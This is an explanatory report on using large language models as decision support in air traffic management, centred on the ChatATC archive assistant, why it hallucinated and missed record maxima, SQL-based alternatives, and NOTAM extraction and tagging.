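# Generative AI as decision support in air traffic management: uses outside flight-critical functions, risks and assurance

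## What lies outside flight-critical control, and what generative models could do there

Air traffic management (ATM) covers all the services that keep air traffic safe and moving. Its best-known part is air traffic control, in which a person at a radar display or in a tower tells pilots where and when to fly. ATM also involves a great deal of reading, writing and planning, with material such as weather discussions, notices about closed runways, records of old delays, safety reports and trainee course material. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers and air traffic organisations have tried out large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind it, on this work. One early prototype, ChatATC, answers questions about past traffic restrictions. Such tools offer decision support, which means that they supply information or advice and a person decides what to do with it.

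People who propose such tools often add that the work is not safety-critical. Abdulhak, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CHATATC*, make this a condition of use. They argue that LLM output can be false and hard to verify, so these tools belong only in "non-safety critical settings". Whether a planning office is such a setting depends on what safeguards would keep a planner's mistake from affecting an aircraft.

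### Controllers, traffic managers and airspace planners

A controller keeps aircraft apart in one block of airspace, called a sector, or in one part of an airport. The required horizontal distance ranges from 3 to 10 nautical miles, depending on the phase of flight and the equipment, and the usual vertical distance at cruising heights is 1,000 feet. The controller works at most minutes ahead. Keeping aircraft apart is the clearest case of a flight-critical function, one whose failure can directly endanger an aircraft.

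In flow management, traffic managers balance expected traffic against capacity hours or days ahead, and give no instructions to aircraft. The *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body of air traffic service providers, recommends that they first get more out of the capacity they have, for instance by redrawing sectors or adding staff. They should delay or reroute flights only if that falls short.

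An airspace planner works on sectors and routes over months. The jobs inform one another. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic services in the United States, links sector design to daily overloads in its handbook. Under *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, a sector that needs traffic restrictions at the same time every day must be analyzed in more depth, which may lead to new sector boundaries. If the local facility cannot fix the problem, it sends a staff study to a regional office, which must send the national Command Center a draft action plan within 60 days.

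Sources differ in what they mean by "strategic" and "tactical". In the international scheme that CANSO follows, "strategic" flow management happens more than a week ahead and "tactical" flow management happens on the day itself. American writers often use "strategic" for a plan made a few hours ahead. *ChatATC* (Abdulhak, Govindjee and colleagues, 2024) uses "tactical" for the separation of aircraft, which the CANSO scheme does not count as flow management. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a tool is for "strategic use only" unless they know which scheme it follows.

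The FAA also separates these jobs in its organisation chart, and it is changing where the division falls. Some of its traffic managers work at the Command Center in Virginia, and others work in traffic management units inside the control facilities. Under the *System Operations Services (AJR) Realignment Overview* (2026), the FAA is transferring the function of those local units from its Air Traffic branch to System Operations, to tie local and national flow management together.

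### A stormy day at a busy airport

Suppose thunderstorms will reach a busy airport in the eastern United States in mid-afternoon. This example uses real procedures, but the storm and the airport's figures are invented.

The evening before, a planning team at the Command Center writes an Advance Plan with the next day's likely constraints. In a training case from UCAR, a consortium of American universities that teaches aviation weather, the Command Center, control centres and airlines would already discuss the chance of storms on their 7 p.m. call, and the Command Center would confirm its staffing.

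The Aviation Weather Center's *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Forecast help* describes the next step, a storm forecast map issued every two hours that shows conditions 4, 6 and 8 hours later. The map includes an area of storms only if it meets four thresholds: radar echoes of at least 40 dBZ (a measure of their strength), echo tops at 25,000 feet or higher, coverage of at least a quarter of the area, and forecaster confidence of at least 50%. The forecast also goes out as lines of coded text. According to the FAA's *Updated TCF Training 2022 WET* (2022), meteorologists in the 2022 season debated each draft in half-hour written sessions, gave reasons for the changes they wanted, and issued the result 45 minutes before the planning call. For a 7:15 a.m. call, the forecast would come out at 6:30, and its 8-hour map would show conditions at 2:30 p.m., about when the storm is due.

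At 7:15 a.m. Eastern time, the planning team opens the first web conference of the day. Under the FAA's *Section 21. Operations Plan*, the conference repeats every two hours, usually until 9:15 p.m., and should take less than half an hour. Forecasters, control facilities and airline planners go through a checklist that includes staffing, equipment, runway configuration, expected volume and military activity. The team then writes an Operations Plan, posts it online and issues it as a numbered advisory. It writes foreseeable decisions as "IF, THEN" clauses, for example: IF storms close the western arrival route by 1 p.m., THEN start a ground delay program. Even when the IF condition is met, traffic managers must contact every en route facility the measure affects before they start it.

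By late morning the storm is on schedule, and the Command Center proposes a ground delay program (GDP), which holds flights at their departure airports because the destination cannot take them all on time. Suppose the airport expects 45 arrivals in each of two hours and the storm cuts its capacity to 30 an hour. NBAA's *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, written for business aviation operators, describes the basic method, in which software gives each flight an arrival slot and adds delay in sequence until demand equals capacity. With slots two minutes apart, 15 flights are still waiting after the first hour and 30 after the second, so the last flight of the second hour lands about an hour late. Each departure time is the slot time minus the flying time, so a flight with a 3:40 p.m. slot and a flying time of two hours and ten minutes should take off at 1:30 p.m.

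The aircraft thus waits on the ground instead of circling near its destination. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes these programs as covering departures from the contiguous United States and some Canadian airports. It stresses that aircraft should leave as close as possible to their assigned times, because the accuracy of the traffic flow at the destination depends on it.

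The program is written as text. Abdulhak and colleagues use a proposal for Newark on 18 November 2022 as a test case. It listed wind as the reason, a rate of 34 arrivals an hour rising to 38, an average delay of 44 minutes and a maximum of 105. Control facilities get a formatted message with the type of program, the reason and the time of the next update, according to *Spreading The Word Via The Strip*, an article in the magazine *Flying*. Facility managers use the plan to brief their staff.

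When the traffic reaches the controller's screen in the afternoon, little of the morning's written material comes with it. The controller sees the plan mainly as a number of aircraft and the gaps between them. The local traffic management unit watches a monitor that compares predicted traffic in each sector with a threshold, at least 1 hour ahead and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. When a red alert appears, the unit analyses it, tells the affected area what to expect and what to do, and writes a log entry that it must keep for 45 days. There is more to read the next day. The FAA's *Stakeholder Engagement Team*, which works on how the agency and its users learn from past operations, is concerned with a daily review of the traffic decisions.

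### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training shows it enormous quantities of text and adjusts the numbers so that the function gives a high probability to whatever word or word fragment (a "token") really came next. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers. To answer a question, the software feeds the question in, obtains a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

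P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Since the software normally picks with some randomness among the likelier tokens, the same question can produce different answers.

Nothing in that product depends on a record of what happened, which is why models hallucinate, producing output that is false or absent from its source but presented as fact. Suppose someone asks for a program's arrival rate, and after the words "the program rate was" the model gives 34 a probability of 0.4, 38 a probability of 0.35 and 30 a probability of 0.25. If the true rate was 38, the model will print a wrong rate in about two runs out of three, in a sentence that reads as well as the right one. Abdulhak and colleagues describe hallucinations as "unrealistic or implausible" output, but plausible ones are worse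 for a traffic manager, who would notice an arrival rate of 340 but might not question 34.

Fine-tuning and retrieval are two common ways to bring an organisation's own records into a model's answers. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on those records, such as twenty years of GDP notices, and so changes the numbers inside the model. The model learns the form and typical content of the notices but keeps no copies to consult, and it needs more training to cover new ones. Retrieval leaves the model's numbers unchanged. A search program finds stored documents that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. New notices only need to be added to the store, and users can check the answer against the retrieved text. Pasting documents into the prompt by hand, which the ChatATC researchers call in-prompt learning, works the same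 way without the search.

Retrieval makes hallucination rarer but does not eliminate it. The search may fetch the notice for the wrong day or miss a later revision, and the model may still misstate a passage it has retrieved. Retrieval is also poorly suited to questions such as finding the longest delay in twenty years, because the answer requires comparing every record and the search might return only ten passages. Newer systems have the model write and run a database query, which can make the comparison exactly, and the query is then the place to look for mistakes.

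The uses discussed here involve generative models, which produce new content such as text, rather than predictive models, which produce forecasts or scores. (An LLM does predict tokens, but as a means of writing.) The FAA's main flow management system was making predictions long before chatbots existed. ICAO's *US Experience with Air Traffic Management* describes how the system turns airline schedules and flight plans into updated predictions of demand. People easily confuse the two kinds of model. For example, critics have attacked SMART, an FAA planning tool, as if it were generative, though officials call it predictive.

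The difference matters most when someone has to check the output. Predictive models sometimes fail badly, but their failures are easier to count than those of generative models. If a predictive model forecasts 38 flights and 48 turn up, the error is ten. A year of such errors gives an average, a spread and a list of the days on which the model does badly. A summary that leaves out an important reroute has no comparable measure of error. Someone has to read the originals to find the omission, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

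### Candidate uses, from the archive towards the aircraft

A generative model could be used in many ways on the stormy day. The use farthest from the aircraft is recall, such as finding out what traffic managers did the last time these winds hit Newark. Abdulhak and colleagues, one of whom is a traffic management officer at the Command Center, report that finding similar past days is slow and difficult for individual traffic managers. A false answer from the model would give them a wrong precedent.

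Summarising is a step closer to flight-critical control because the text concerns the current day's operations. A model could condense the night's advisories for the person taking over at 6 a.m., and the main risk is that it leaves something out. The next step is drafting, where the model writes a first version of an advisory, log entry or staff study, and a person corrects and signs it. This review is a real check if the person has time to do it properly, but any mistake they miss reaches every facility on the distribution list.

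Training affects operations less immediately than drafting does. But a trainee who learns a wrong rule from a model-written exercise takes it into the operations room months later, when nobody is reviewing the exercise any more.

Planning advice, where the model suggests the start time, rate or route, is the use closest to the aircraft. Such advice changes how many aircraft arrive in a controller's sector. ChatATC's designers deliberately left this function out and warn users not to treat the system as a prediction or optimisation tool.

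Control itself is not on the list, and one experiment illustrates why. Abdulhak and colleagues connected a model to a simulator with two aircraft on a collision course and ran the same scene 50 times for each kind of instruction. The model kept the aircraft apart in all 50 runs when it could change altitude, in 33 when it could change only speed, and in 30 when it could change only heading. These 2024 results cover a single encounter, and newer models may well do better. But a 60% success rate is unacceptable for separating aircraft, even though it is tolerable in a search assistant whose user checks the answer.

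The order is only a rough guide, because a tool's place in it can change even when the software doesn't. A traffic manager who asks at 11 a.m. for past wind programs at Newark, reads "34 an hour" and types 34 into today's program has used a recall tool for planning advice. The ChatATC researchers are particularly concerned about over-reliance, and psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough.

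### Two meanings of "not safety-critical"

When someone calls a tool "not safety-critical", they may mean that it issues no instructions to aircraft, or that its errors cannot raise the risk to an aircraft. Anyone can verify the first claim by checking what the tool connects to. The second is much broader because it covers everyone who acts on the output and everything that might stop a mistake along the way. Abdulhak and colleagues limit the danger of hallucination by leaving the final decision with a human operator, but a decision based on a false summary may still be unsafe.

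Suppose a sector has a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour. *ATM Sector Management* defines declared capacity as a figure that takes account of weather, staff, equipment and anything else that affects the controller's workload. The automated forecast for 3 p.m., built from the flight plans on file, is 38. A traffic manager asks an LLM to summarise the morning's reroutes to check whether that forecast will hold. The summary omits a reroute that will send ten more flights an hour through the sector. The manager leaves the plan unchanged, nobody arranges a second controller, and 48 aircraft arrive, eight more than the declared capacity.

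The LLM has issued no instructions, a qualified controller has been responsible for every aircraft throughout, and a human has made every decision. But aircraft now enter the sector every 75 seconds instead of every 90. If each stays for 12 minutes, the controller has between nine and ten on the screen at a time, compared with eight at full capacity. Eight aircraft make 28 pairs, and ten make 45. Most of those pairs will never come near each other, but the controller has to confirm this and has less time for each pair.

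The industry treats such an hour as a safety matter. France's civil aviation authority, DGAC (2018), defines an "over-delivery" as traffic 10% above declared capacity and counts it as a safety issue. For this sector the threshold is 44, and 48 is well above it. *Sector Over-Deliveries Due to Non-Adherence*, an article from the aviation safety library SKYbrary, lists potentially excessive workload among the effects. The ordinary causes it gives are flights leaving at the wrong time, flying at a different level than planned, or taking a short cut, all of which can happen without an LLM.

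FAA and European sources suggest that a planning tool can raise risk even if it has no link to any aircraft. European usage is the more direct about safety. *ATFM Regulations*, another SKYbrary article, says flow restrictions exist so that excessive controller workload does not compromise safety. If flow management protects controllers from overload, a mistake in it can remove that protection. One possible defence of the label is that flow management is about efficiency, and the FAA's wording lends some support, since its sector alert warns that "efficiency may be degraded". But the same handbook section lets facilities adjust the threshold when something affects their ability to work traffic "safely and efficiently".

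The size of the risk depends on several defences. One is that the forecast itself may improve. Once the airlines file the new routes, the predicted count rises towards 48 and the sector monitor raises an alert. This works because the monitor uses flight plans, not the LLM's summary. Gilbo, Smith and McKinney (2014) explain in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* that the American system declares an alert when predicted demand exceeds the threshold. It works in 15-minute intervals, not by the hour as in the invented case. If the prediction stays too low, there is no alert, and reroutes that aircraft receive in flight may show up in the prediction very late.

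With an hour's warning of an overload, the supervisor can split the sector between two controllers, if a second one is on duty, or add an assistant to take over coordination with neighbouring sectors. Traffic managers can order a ground stop to keep more flights from taking off, and controllers upstream can widen the spacing between aircraft already in the air, reroute them or put them into holding patterns. After that, the sector's controller must handle the remaining traffic, with conflict alerts on the display and collision-avoidance equipment on board as the last resort. One of these steps will usually end the overload. Each takes somebody's attention, however, and on a stormy afternoon controllers in neighbouring sectors may be too busy to help.

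Reporting is the slowest defence and protects only later flights. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires staff to report a significant sector overload that could degrade the service, and the Spanish provider ENAIRE reminds its controllers of this in *CLIP Seguridad 36*. The FAA also requires an analysis after the event, but that analysis starts from documented alerts, so if the forecast never showed the overload, the log may contain nothing to analyse.

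## ChatATC: asking a language model about past ground delay programs

The Command Center issues a short official notice each time it proposes, starts, changes or cancels a ground delay program. ChatATC is a research prototype that lets a traffic manager question the archive of these notices in plain English. Max Li, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, told *Aerospace America* that the idea came up at a conference. Wayne Hubbard, an FAA traffic management officer, had complained to him that some plans were a pain to draft. New York alone needs a ground delay program at least once a week, and traffic managers wondered why each one felt like starting from scratch. Hubbard joined the project, along with researchers at Michigan and Stanford.

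ChatATC had a forerunner in AviationGPT, a general-purpose language model for aviation that Wang and colleagues built in 2023. According to Abdulhak and colleagues, Wang's team took an existing model and continued training it on aviation text, such as the logs of national traffic managers. ChatATC covers a much narrower subject and, despite the wording of its paper, probably works differently.

The ChatATC team collected 86,842 notices from an FAA website, covering 146 airports from February 2000 to November 2023. Each proposal, start, revision or cancellation of a program counts as a separate notice. The researchers stored the raw text of each notice alongside parsed values such as the program's duration and arrival rate. The language model received only the raw text. Ordinary software turned the parsed values into charts, which show, for instance, that programs last longer in winter.

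### Thirteen notices in a prompt, five hundred in a file

In the simpler of the two set-ups, the researchers pasted notices directly into GPT-4's prompt through the University of Michigan's self-hosted chat service. The full archive was far too long for the prompt, so they used only the 13 notices with the most words. They then asked about "the" Newark program. The model described the program proposed on 18 November 2022 because of wind, including its hourly rates, average and maximum delay, the departure airports it covered and the deadline for updates from users.

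Abdulhak and colleagues checked the raw text of the 13 notices and report that the model extracted the parameters accurately. However, the printed answer lists only nine rates for a program that runs ten hours, from 18:00 to 03:59 UTC. The original notice may have the same gap, or the model may have dropped an hour. Either way, a person skimming a fluent paragraph could easily miss the discrepancy.

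For the larger set-up, the team used Maizey, a university tool that lets staff and students build chatbots on their own documents. They made one version for San Francisco and one for Newark, two airports that often need ground delay programs, and loaded each with the 500 longest notices for its airport. The combined 1,000 notices were a little over 1% of the archive. The researchers chose 500 to limit the computing burden and say that the selection offered a range of program settings, but the longest notices are not a representative sample. Routine programs, which ChatATC is supposed to help with, probably produce short notices because they have nothing unusual to explain.

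The San Francisco version could find a program by date, rate or cause. Abdulhak and colleagues list rates, durations and reasons among its correct answers. When they asked for an example of a program due to weather, it returned a "proposed" program for low ceilings, with a maximum delay of 64 minutes and an average of 35.8. Traffic managers sometimes drop a proposal when the weather turns out better than forecast, so a user looking for a precedent would still have to check whether this one ran.

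ChatATC failed most clearly on a question about the whole archive. When the team asked which San Francisco program had the highest maximum delay, it returned 784 minutes, about 13 hours, and cited the number of a notice dated 16 February 2009. A manual search of the San Francisco programs found a maximum of 1,444 minutes, just over 24 hours.

Another failure appeared after the researchers tried to improve the tool by adding standing instructions (a "system prompt"). These told the model to give the date, times, rate, runway configuration and cause of each program as a bulleted list. The answers became tidier and more consistent, but ChatATC could no longer retrieve exact dates, even though the date was the first item on the list and appears in the raw text of the notices. This matters because a traffic manager needs the date to look up the original notice.

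### Fine-tuning or retrieval?

Abdulhak and colleagues write that they used Maizey to fine-tune GPT-4. If so, the model would have had no notices to consult when answering a question. The university's documentation instead describes a tool that searches the user's documents. According to the University of Michigan's *Guidance on AI Settings in U-M Maizey*, the tool builds its answers from "chunks", small pieces of those documents, and uses four of them by default. Some projects need a prompt that ends with a slot for context followed by the user's question. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M Maizey In Depth*, project owners should reindex their data when the content changes, which is how a search store is updated.

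Both pages describe the current tool, but the experiment dates from early 2024. Closer to that time, Lin (2024), an intern in the university's IT department, wrote in *RAGs to Research*, an article for the university's IT news, that "Maizey is a RAG", short for retrieval-augmented generation. The paper's wording may have come from the University of Michigan, which in November 2023 advertised chatbots "trained on their data", meaning the users' data (*U-M Maizey AI tool gets new interface, extends no-cost service until 2024*, 2023). So ChatATC was very probably a retrieval system.

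This partly helps the design because new ground delay programs could be added without the periodic retraining that the researchers expected. Maizey can also cite the source documents behind an answer, but that would have helped little here because the team had combined its notices into a single text file.

Retrieval may also explain the lost dates. When software splits a long file into chunks, it can separate the date in a notice's heading from the rates and delays further down, so the model receives a program without its date. The instructions could also be the cause. Lin found that his own chatbot gave much the same answers as the plain one, as if it had no access to his papers, until he rewrote its system prompt, so the prompt can affect how much the model uses the retrieved text. Abdulhak and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest trying other file formats or telling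 the model where in a notice to look for the date.

### Why the maximum came out wrong

Finding the highest delay requires checking every record and comparing the numbers, and ChatATC could go wrong at either step. It held only 500 San Francisco notices, and the paper doesn't mention whether the 1,444-minute notice was one of them. If it wasn't, no model could have found it in that set.

Even if it was, the search probably wouldn't have found it. A retrieval system ranks passages by how closely their meaning resembles the question. Every delay program notice mentions maximum delays, so they all match about equally well, and the size of the delay hardly affects the ranking. The paper doesn't say how many chunks ChatATC retrieves, but the tool's default is four. With that default and one notice per chunk, a ranking that ignored the size of the delays would have a 4 in 500 chance, or 0.8%, of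 retrieving the right notice. The model would then report the largest delay among the four notices retrieved.

An error of this kind runs in one direction. Write D for all the delays in the archive and S for those the model sees. Since S is a part of D,

max(S) ≤ max(D)

and the two are equal only if S happens to contain the record-holder. A model that reads its notices correctly can therefore understate a maximum but never overstate it. Counts behave in the same way. Averages can miss in either direction, and a sample of unusually long notices may push them consistently to one side.

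A citation does not protect against a wrong answer about which delay was the longest. If the notice of 16 February 2009 really contains a delay of 784 minutes, a careful traffic manager who looks it up will confirm that figure without learning whether another program had a longer delay.

Researchers in other fields have run into the same limit. Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, give the example of finding the youngest candidate in a pile of CVs, where missing a single CV can make the answer wrong. A system cannot answer a question that draws on more documents than it retrieves, however good its model is. One response is to keep searching. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) introduces a benchmark of such questions and proposes a system that retrieves and checks repeatedly until it stops finding new matches. Another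 response is to put everything into the prompt, which has become more practical as models accept longer inputs; 500 short notices might well fit today. In Koshorek and colleagues' experiments, though, a long-context model did substantially worse than a system that first turned the documents into a table.

The problem extends beyond questions about extremes. Abdulhak and colleagues play down the failure because traffic managers are less likely to ask for extremes than for the rate or cause of a particular program. They may be right, but the paper's own example of a useful request is a summary of past Newark programs due to wind. A proper answer would cover all of them, and there may be hundreds. A summary built from four notices would read just as smoothly, and the user could not tell from it how many programs had been left out.

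### Letting the model write a database query

The alternative is to give the comparing to software that does it reliably. Suppose a table called notices has one row per notice, with columns for the airport, date, advisory number and maximum delay in minutes. The language model only has to translate the question into SQL, the standard query language for databases:

```
SELECT issue_date, advisory_no, max_delay
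FROM notices
WHERE airport = 'SFO'
ORDER BY max_delay DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The database program sorts every San Francisco row by delay and returns the top one. If the table is complete, that is the notice with 1,444 minutes. The model then puts the result into a sentence.

Koshorek and colleagues automate the whole process. A model proposes the columns from 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions, then fills in a row for each document. Software checks that every value has the right type, such as a number for a delay. Later questions become SQL queries on the finished table. Ground delay notices need less of this processing because they follow a set format, and the ChatATC team had already parsed some of the values. But the team's charts start in 2010 because the FAA stored program parameters differently before then. A table with the same starting point would leave out almost ten years of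 programs, including the 2009 program that the model cited.

The type check also can't detect a wrong value of the right type. It would reject "low ceilings" as a delay but accept 784 where the notice has 1,444.

The new danger is a query that runs without complaint and answers a different question. The archive offers several ways to get there:

- A model asked how many programs San Francisco had last year may count rows. The rows are notices, so the program with five notices counts five times.
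- The query above takes in proposals. Its winner could be a program that never started.
- If the table stores delays as text, the database sorts them like words. It then ranks 784 above 1,444, because 7 comes after 1, and ranks 99 above both.
- Arrival rates are normally per hour, but Abdulhak and colleagues mention that traffic managers occasionally set them per 15 minutes. An average over the column would mix the two.

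None of these produces an error message. Developers call them semantic errors, and they are common. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 4,602 incorrect queries. On one of the two benchmarks in that analysis, the model had misread the question or the database in 36.1% of the errors. Asking the model to check its own work doesn't help much. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports that self-correction did not repair semantic errors. According to *SQLens* (2025), a model tends to favour its own output and so misses many of its mistakes.

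*Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) compared the two approaches on American company filings, asking each system 20 questions three times. Generated SQL answered 10 questions correctly on all three attempts, and similarity retrieval answered 3. But SQL also gave all six of the confident but false answers, each time by merging different people who shared a surname. This preprint tested one model on one collection of documents, and Amin does not claim that the results extend further. The same pattern is plausible for flight notices, where a query can merge different programs.

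Amin's retrieval results also support Abdulhak and colleagues' decision to build a separate version of ChatATC for each airport. In Amin's results, similarity search did badly even on questions about a single filing, because the meaning of a passage doesn't indicate which company it belongs to. Building separate versions meant that the ChatATC team did the equivalent filtering by airport by hand, but the search still had to sort out dates, runways and causes.

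Queries have a great advantage over free text because someone can check them in advance. An analyst who knows the archive could write and test a few dozen queries for the questions traffic managers actually ask, leaving the model to pick one and fill in the airport and dates. Each answer could then include a description of what was counted, such as "programs that started, 2010 to 2023, proposals excluded". For users who want a description instead of a number, Koshorek and colleagues offer a hybrid in which the query narrows the archive to the matching documents and ordinary retrieval works on those. Even then, row limits need care. The model in Amin's system was instructed to cap its results at 50 rows, and a similar cap on a list of Newark wind programs would again produce an incomplete summary.

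### A warning about the wrong error

The ChatATC team ruled out prediction and optimisation in their paper. They also designed a screen layout with a short note on the home page that ChatATC is not a predictive tool, and with links to a National Weather Service dashboard and the relevant FAA pages.

The home page correctly describes ChatATC as making no predictions, but the tool's wrong answers in the experiments were about the past. A traffic manager who reads that description has no particular reason to doubt an answer about 2009, and may trust the tool more as an archive. A more useful warning would explain that the San Francisco version holds 500 selected notices, cannot find a maximum or a total, and may omit dates. It would also appear beside the answer, since people stop reading home pages after the first few visits.

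The links to FAA records are the stronger safeguard because they lead to evidence that doesn't depend on the model. A user can open the original record and compare the rate, but needs the date to do so, and the team removed the date when it tidied up ChatATC's output. The design also relies on users checking the records.

ChatATC's error rate is unknown because the team never ran a scored test. The paper presents a few example answers and general statements about what worked. It reports no significant difference in accuracy between low and high settings of the model's randomness, but gives no accuracy figures for either. A few good answers are weak evidence of a low error rate. If a system answers 13 out of 13 independent questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 correct answers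 in a row.

Such a test would take little work to build. The parsed values already contain the answers to thousands of questions about individual programs, and a query can compute the totals and maxima. Abdulhak and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that creating a baseline for comparing language models in aviation is a major task for future research.

They also ran no user trial. Hubbard contributed an officer's knowledge of what traffic managers need, but he helped to create the tool, and one person's judgement cannot show how colleagues would use it on a busy shift. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026), a review, recommends that a small pilot give people the same tasks with the new tool and with the existing interface, then measure unsupported statements, how many errors users detect, how long corrections take and workload. The pilot should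 also include outdated records, ambiguous place names and questions outside the tool's scope. For ChatATC, the natural comparison would be a traffic manager using the FAA's advisory pages and a search box. Nobody has shown that ChatATC is faster than that when the time spent checking its answers is included.

### Conflict resolution, training scripts and a phone app

In a follow-up abstract of April 2024, Abdulhak and colleagues gave the name ChatATC to two different tools. One is the archive assistant, for which they repeat the earlier findings without new tests and again ask for user testing with a larger group of traffic managers. The other is the system from the simulator experiment on keeping two aircraft apart. They suspect that altitude changes were easiest because the model can check vertical separation with one subtraction, while a turn requires reasoning about positions over time.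 The shared name is unfortunate because a reader who knows ChatATC as a tool for "non-safety critical" work could find it attached to a system that sends commands to simulated aircraft.

Late in 2024 the team began work on a training tool. Their four-page paper about it, *Generative Stress-Testing for Air Traffic Management Resilience*, appears among the doctoral papers in the proceedings of EUROCONTROL's *16th USA/Europe Air Traffic Management Research and Development Seminar 2025* (2025). Li told Button that instructors need scripts for rare disruptions, and estimated that each takes 15 to 20 hours to write by hand. In the new tool, as he described it, statistical models based on past weather and delays first generate realistic figures, such as wind speeds and the positions of storms. A language model then uses these figures to write a scenario and the response that traffic managers should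 give.

The scenarios here are meant to be invented, and the statistical models keep the weather believable. Li's stated goal is that an officer shouldn't be able to tell a generated scenario from a real day. That tests whether the scenario is realistic, but not whether the model's recommended response is right, and Button's account mentions no separate check on the response. An instructor would have to work through each response before using it, which would reduce the hours saved.

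At Button's request, Michael McCormick, a professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and a former vice president of the FAA's air traffic organisation, reviewed the team's papers. He thought the training tool was viable, particularly for tabletop exercises. He was much less enthusiastic about ChatATC, because he considers ground delay programs relatively easy to analyse, write and monitor. His view contradicts the complaint that started the project. A trial could help settle the disagreement by measuring how long traffic managers spend on these programs and how much of that time they spend looking for precedents.

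The team has built a phone app for research with FAA traffic managers and airline operations managers, and Li told Button that the research could begin in 2026. He warned that the current version still sometimes gives wrong answers and shouldn't inform decisions. In the long term, he would like ChatATC to offer a traffic manager three or four ideas for the plan at hand, even if a couple of them are useless. ChatATC would then be giving planning advice, and the accuracy of its answers about past programs would directly affect the day's traffic.

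## Reading notices and procedures: NOTAMs and letters of agreement

ChatATC searches an archive of past programs, but to plan today's traffic, a traffic manager also needs to know which runways are open and what neighbouring facilities have agreed about routes and altitudes. Runway closures appear in NOTAMs, official notices to flight crews and planners of changes or hazards. Agreed routes and altitudes are in letters of agreement, standing documents in which two or more parties, usually control facilities, set out who does what with the traffic that passes between them. A model that misreads either document can put a false assumption into the plan.

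### A runway closure and an arrival rule

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NOTAM-Evolve*, use a notice from Denver as an example. Its main parts are:

| Line | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Q | KZDV/QMRLC, then further codes | A header that lets computers sort the notice: Denver control region (KZDV), runway (MR), closed (LC) |
| A | KDEN | Denver airport |
| B | 2301010254 | Start: 1 January 2023, 02:54 UTC |
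| C | 2301011200 | End: 1 January 2023, 12:00 UTC |
| E | DEN RWY 17L/35R CLSD | Free text: runway 17L/35R at Denver is closed |

In Denver's local time, the closure ran from 7:54 p.m. on New Year's Eve until 5 a.m.

Letters of agreement read more like ordinary rules. *Natural Language Understanding and Extraction of Flight Constraints*, a NASA paper by Clarke, Zhu and colleagues, gives a sample in which "The ARTCC must route arrivals" introduces two cases. One is "Requesting at or above 12,000 ft MSL via NAVAID unless otherwise coordinated". This means the en route control center (ARTCC) must send arriving flights over a particular radio beacon if they request 12,000 feet above sea level or higher, unless the controllers involved agree otherwise. In the other case, the center must send lower flights along a published arrival route.

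Planners want these texts as structured data because a computer can't easily work out from a folder of PDFs which restrictions affect arrivals from the west after 3 p.m. If every restriction is a row with a place, a start time, an end time and an altitude, a simple query can find the relevant ones, and forecasting software can use them too. Clarke and colleagues want to put the rules into AIXM, a data format for aeronautical information that the FAA and EUROCONTROL maintain. Another reason for structured data is the number of NOTAMs, which Liu and colleagues put at over a million a year worldwide.

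### Precision, recall and the notice nobody reads

Precision and recall measure how well a model picks out relevant notices. Precision is the share of flagged notices that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant notices that the model flags.

Suppose 1,000 notices are in force and 20 matter to this afternoon's plan. The model finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags another 50.

precision = 19 / (19 + 50) = 27.5%

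recall = 19 / 20 = 95%

The planner now reads 69 notices instead of 1,000, even though the precision is very low. At half a minute each, the 50 false flags take 25 minutes to read, which is a small burden compared with the disruption a missed notice could cause. The missed notice is among the 931 that the planner will probably never open. If it closes one of two arrival runways from 3 p.m., the airport might take 24 flights an hour instead of the planned 40. Sixteen flights too many would then arrive every hour, and many would be in the air before anyone noticed.

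The missed notice could also concern a broken taxiway light, in which case the 50 false flags might well be the greater nuisance. Recall weights both misses equally. A planner who finds that most flagged notices are irrelevant may also start to skim them.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model in the example is right about 949 notices, or 94.9%, while a program that never flags anything would be right about 98%. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which combines the two measures:

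F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example it is 0.43. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so a model with a higher F1 can still be worse for a planner if it is more precise but misses more notices.

### The European project that chose NOTAM tagging

Nommon and Tecnalia's *GenAI models for ATM* (2026) is the final report of a one-year project funded by SESAR, the European Union's research partnership for air traffic management. The two Spanish organisations first drew up a catalogue of ten possible uses:

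- conflict-free flight paths near airports
- artificial examples of aircraft getting too close
- passenger numbers at airport security
- aircraft likely to loiter before landing
- taxi speeds and conflicts on the ground
- long-term demand between pairs of airports
- cleaner radio audio for speech recognition
- tags for NOTAMs
- an LLM assistant for traffic managers
- AI-generated video for virtual reality

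The list uses "generative" loosely. A forecast of passenger numbers is a prediction, even if the technique behind it can also generate images.

At an online workshop, experts rated the uses from 1 to 5 on four questions, and the team combined the answers:

suitability = 0.4 × (relevance + added value + available data) − 0.2 × need for interpretability

The last term is negative because generative models are hard to interpret, so uses score higher when people have less need to know why the model gave an answer. On average the experts gave the catalogue 3.9 for relevance but only 3.2 for the value generative AI would add. But few people took part, and Nommon and Tecnalia found that companies competing in NOTAM processing would not share insights in front of one another.

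The team also considered its own interests, the available data and what it could finish in a year. The traffic managers' assistant, which resembles ChatATC, got very high ratings, but the team thought they would learn less from researching it. They left flight paths and long-term demand to larger projects with money to buy data. NOTAM tagging remained, and earlier work on it had an obvious gap. Classifiers put each notice into a single category, although a notice about a closed runway with broken lights belongs in at least two.

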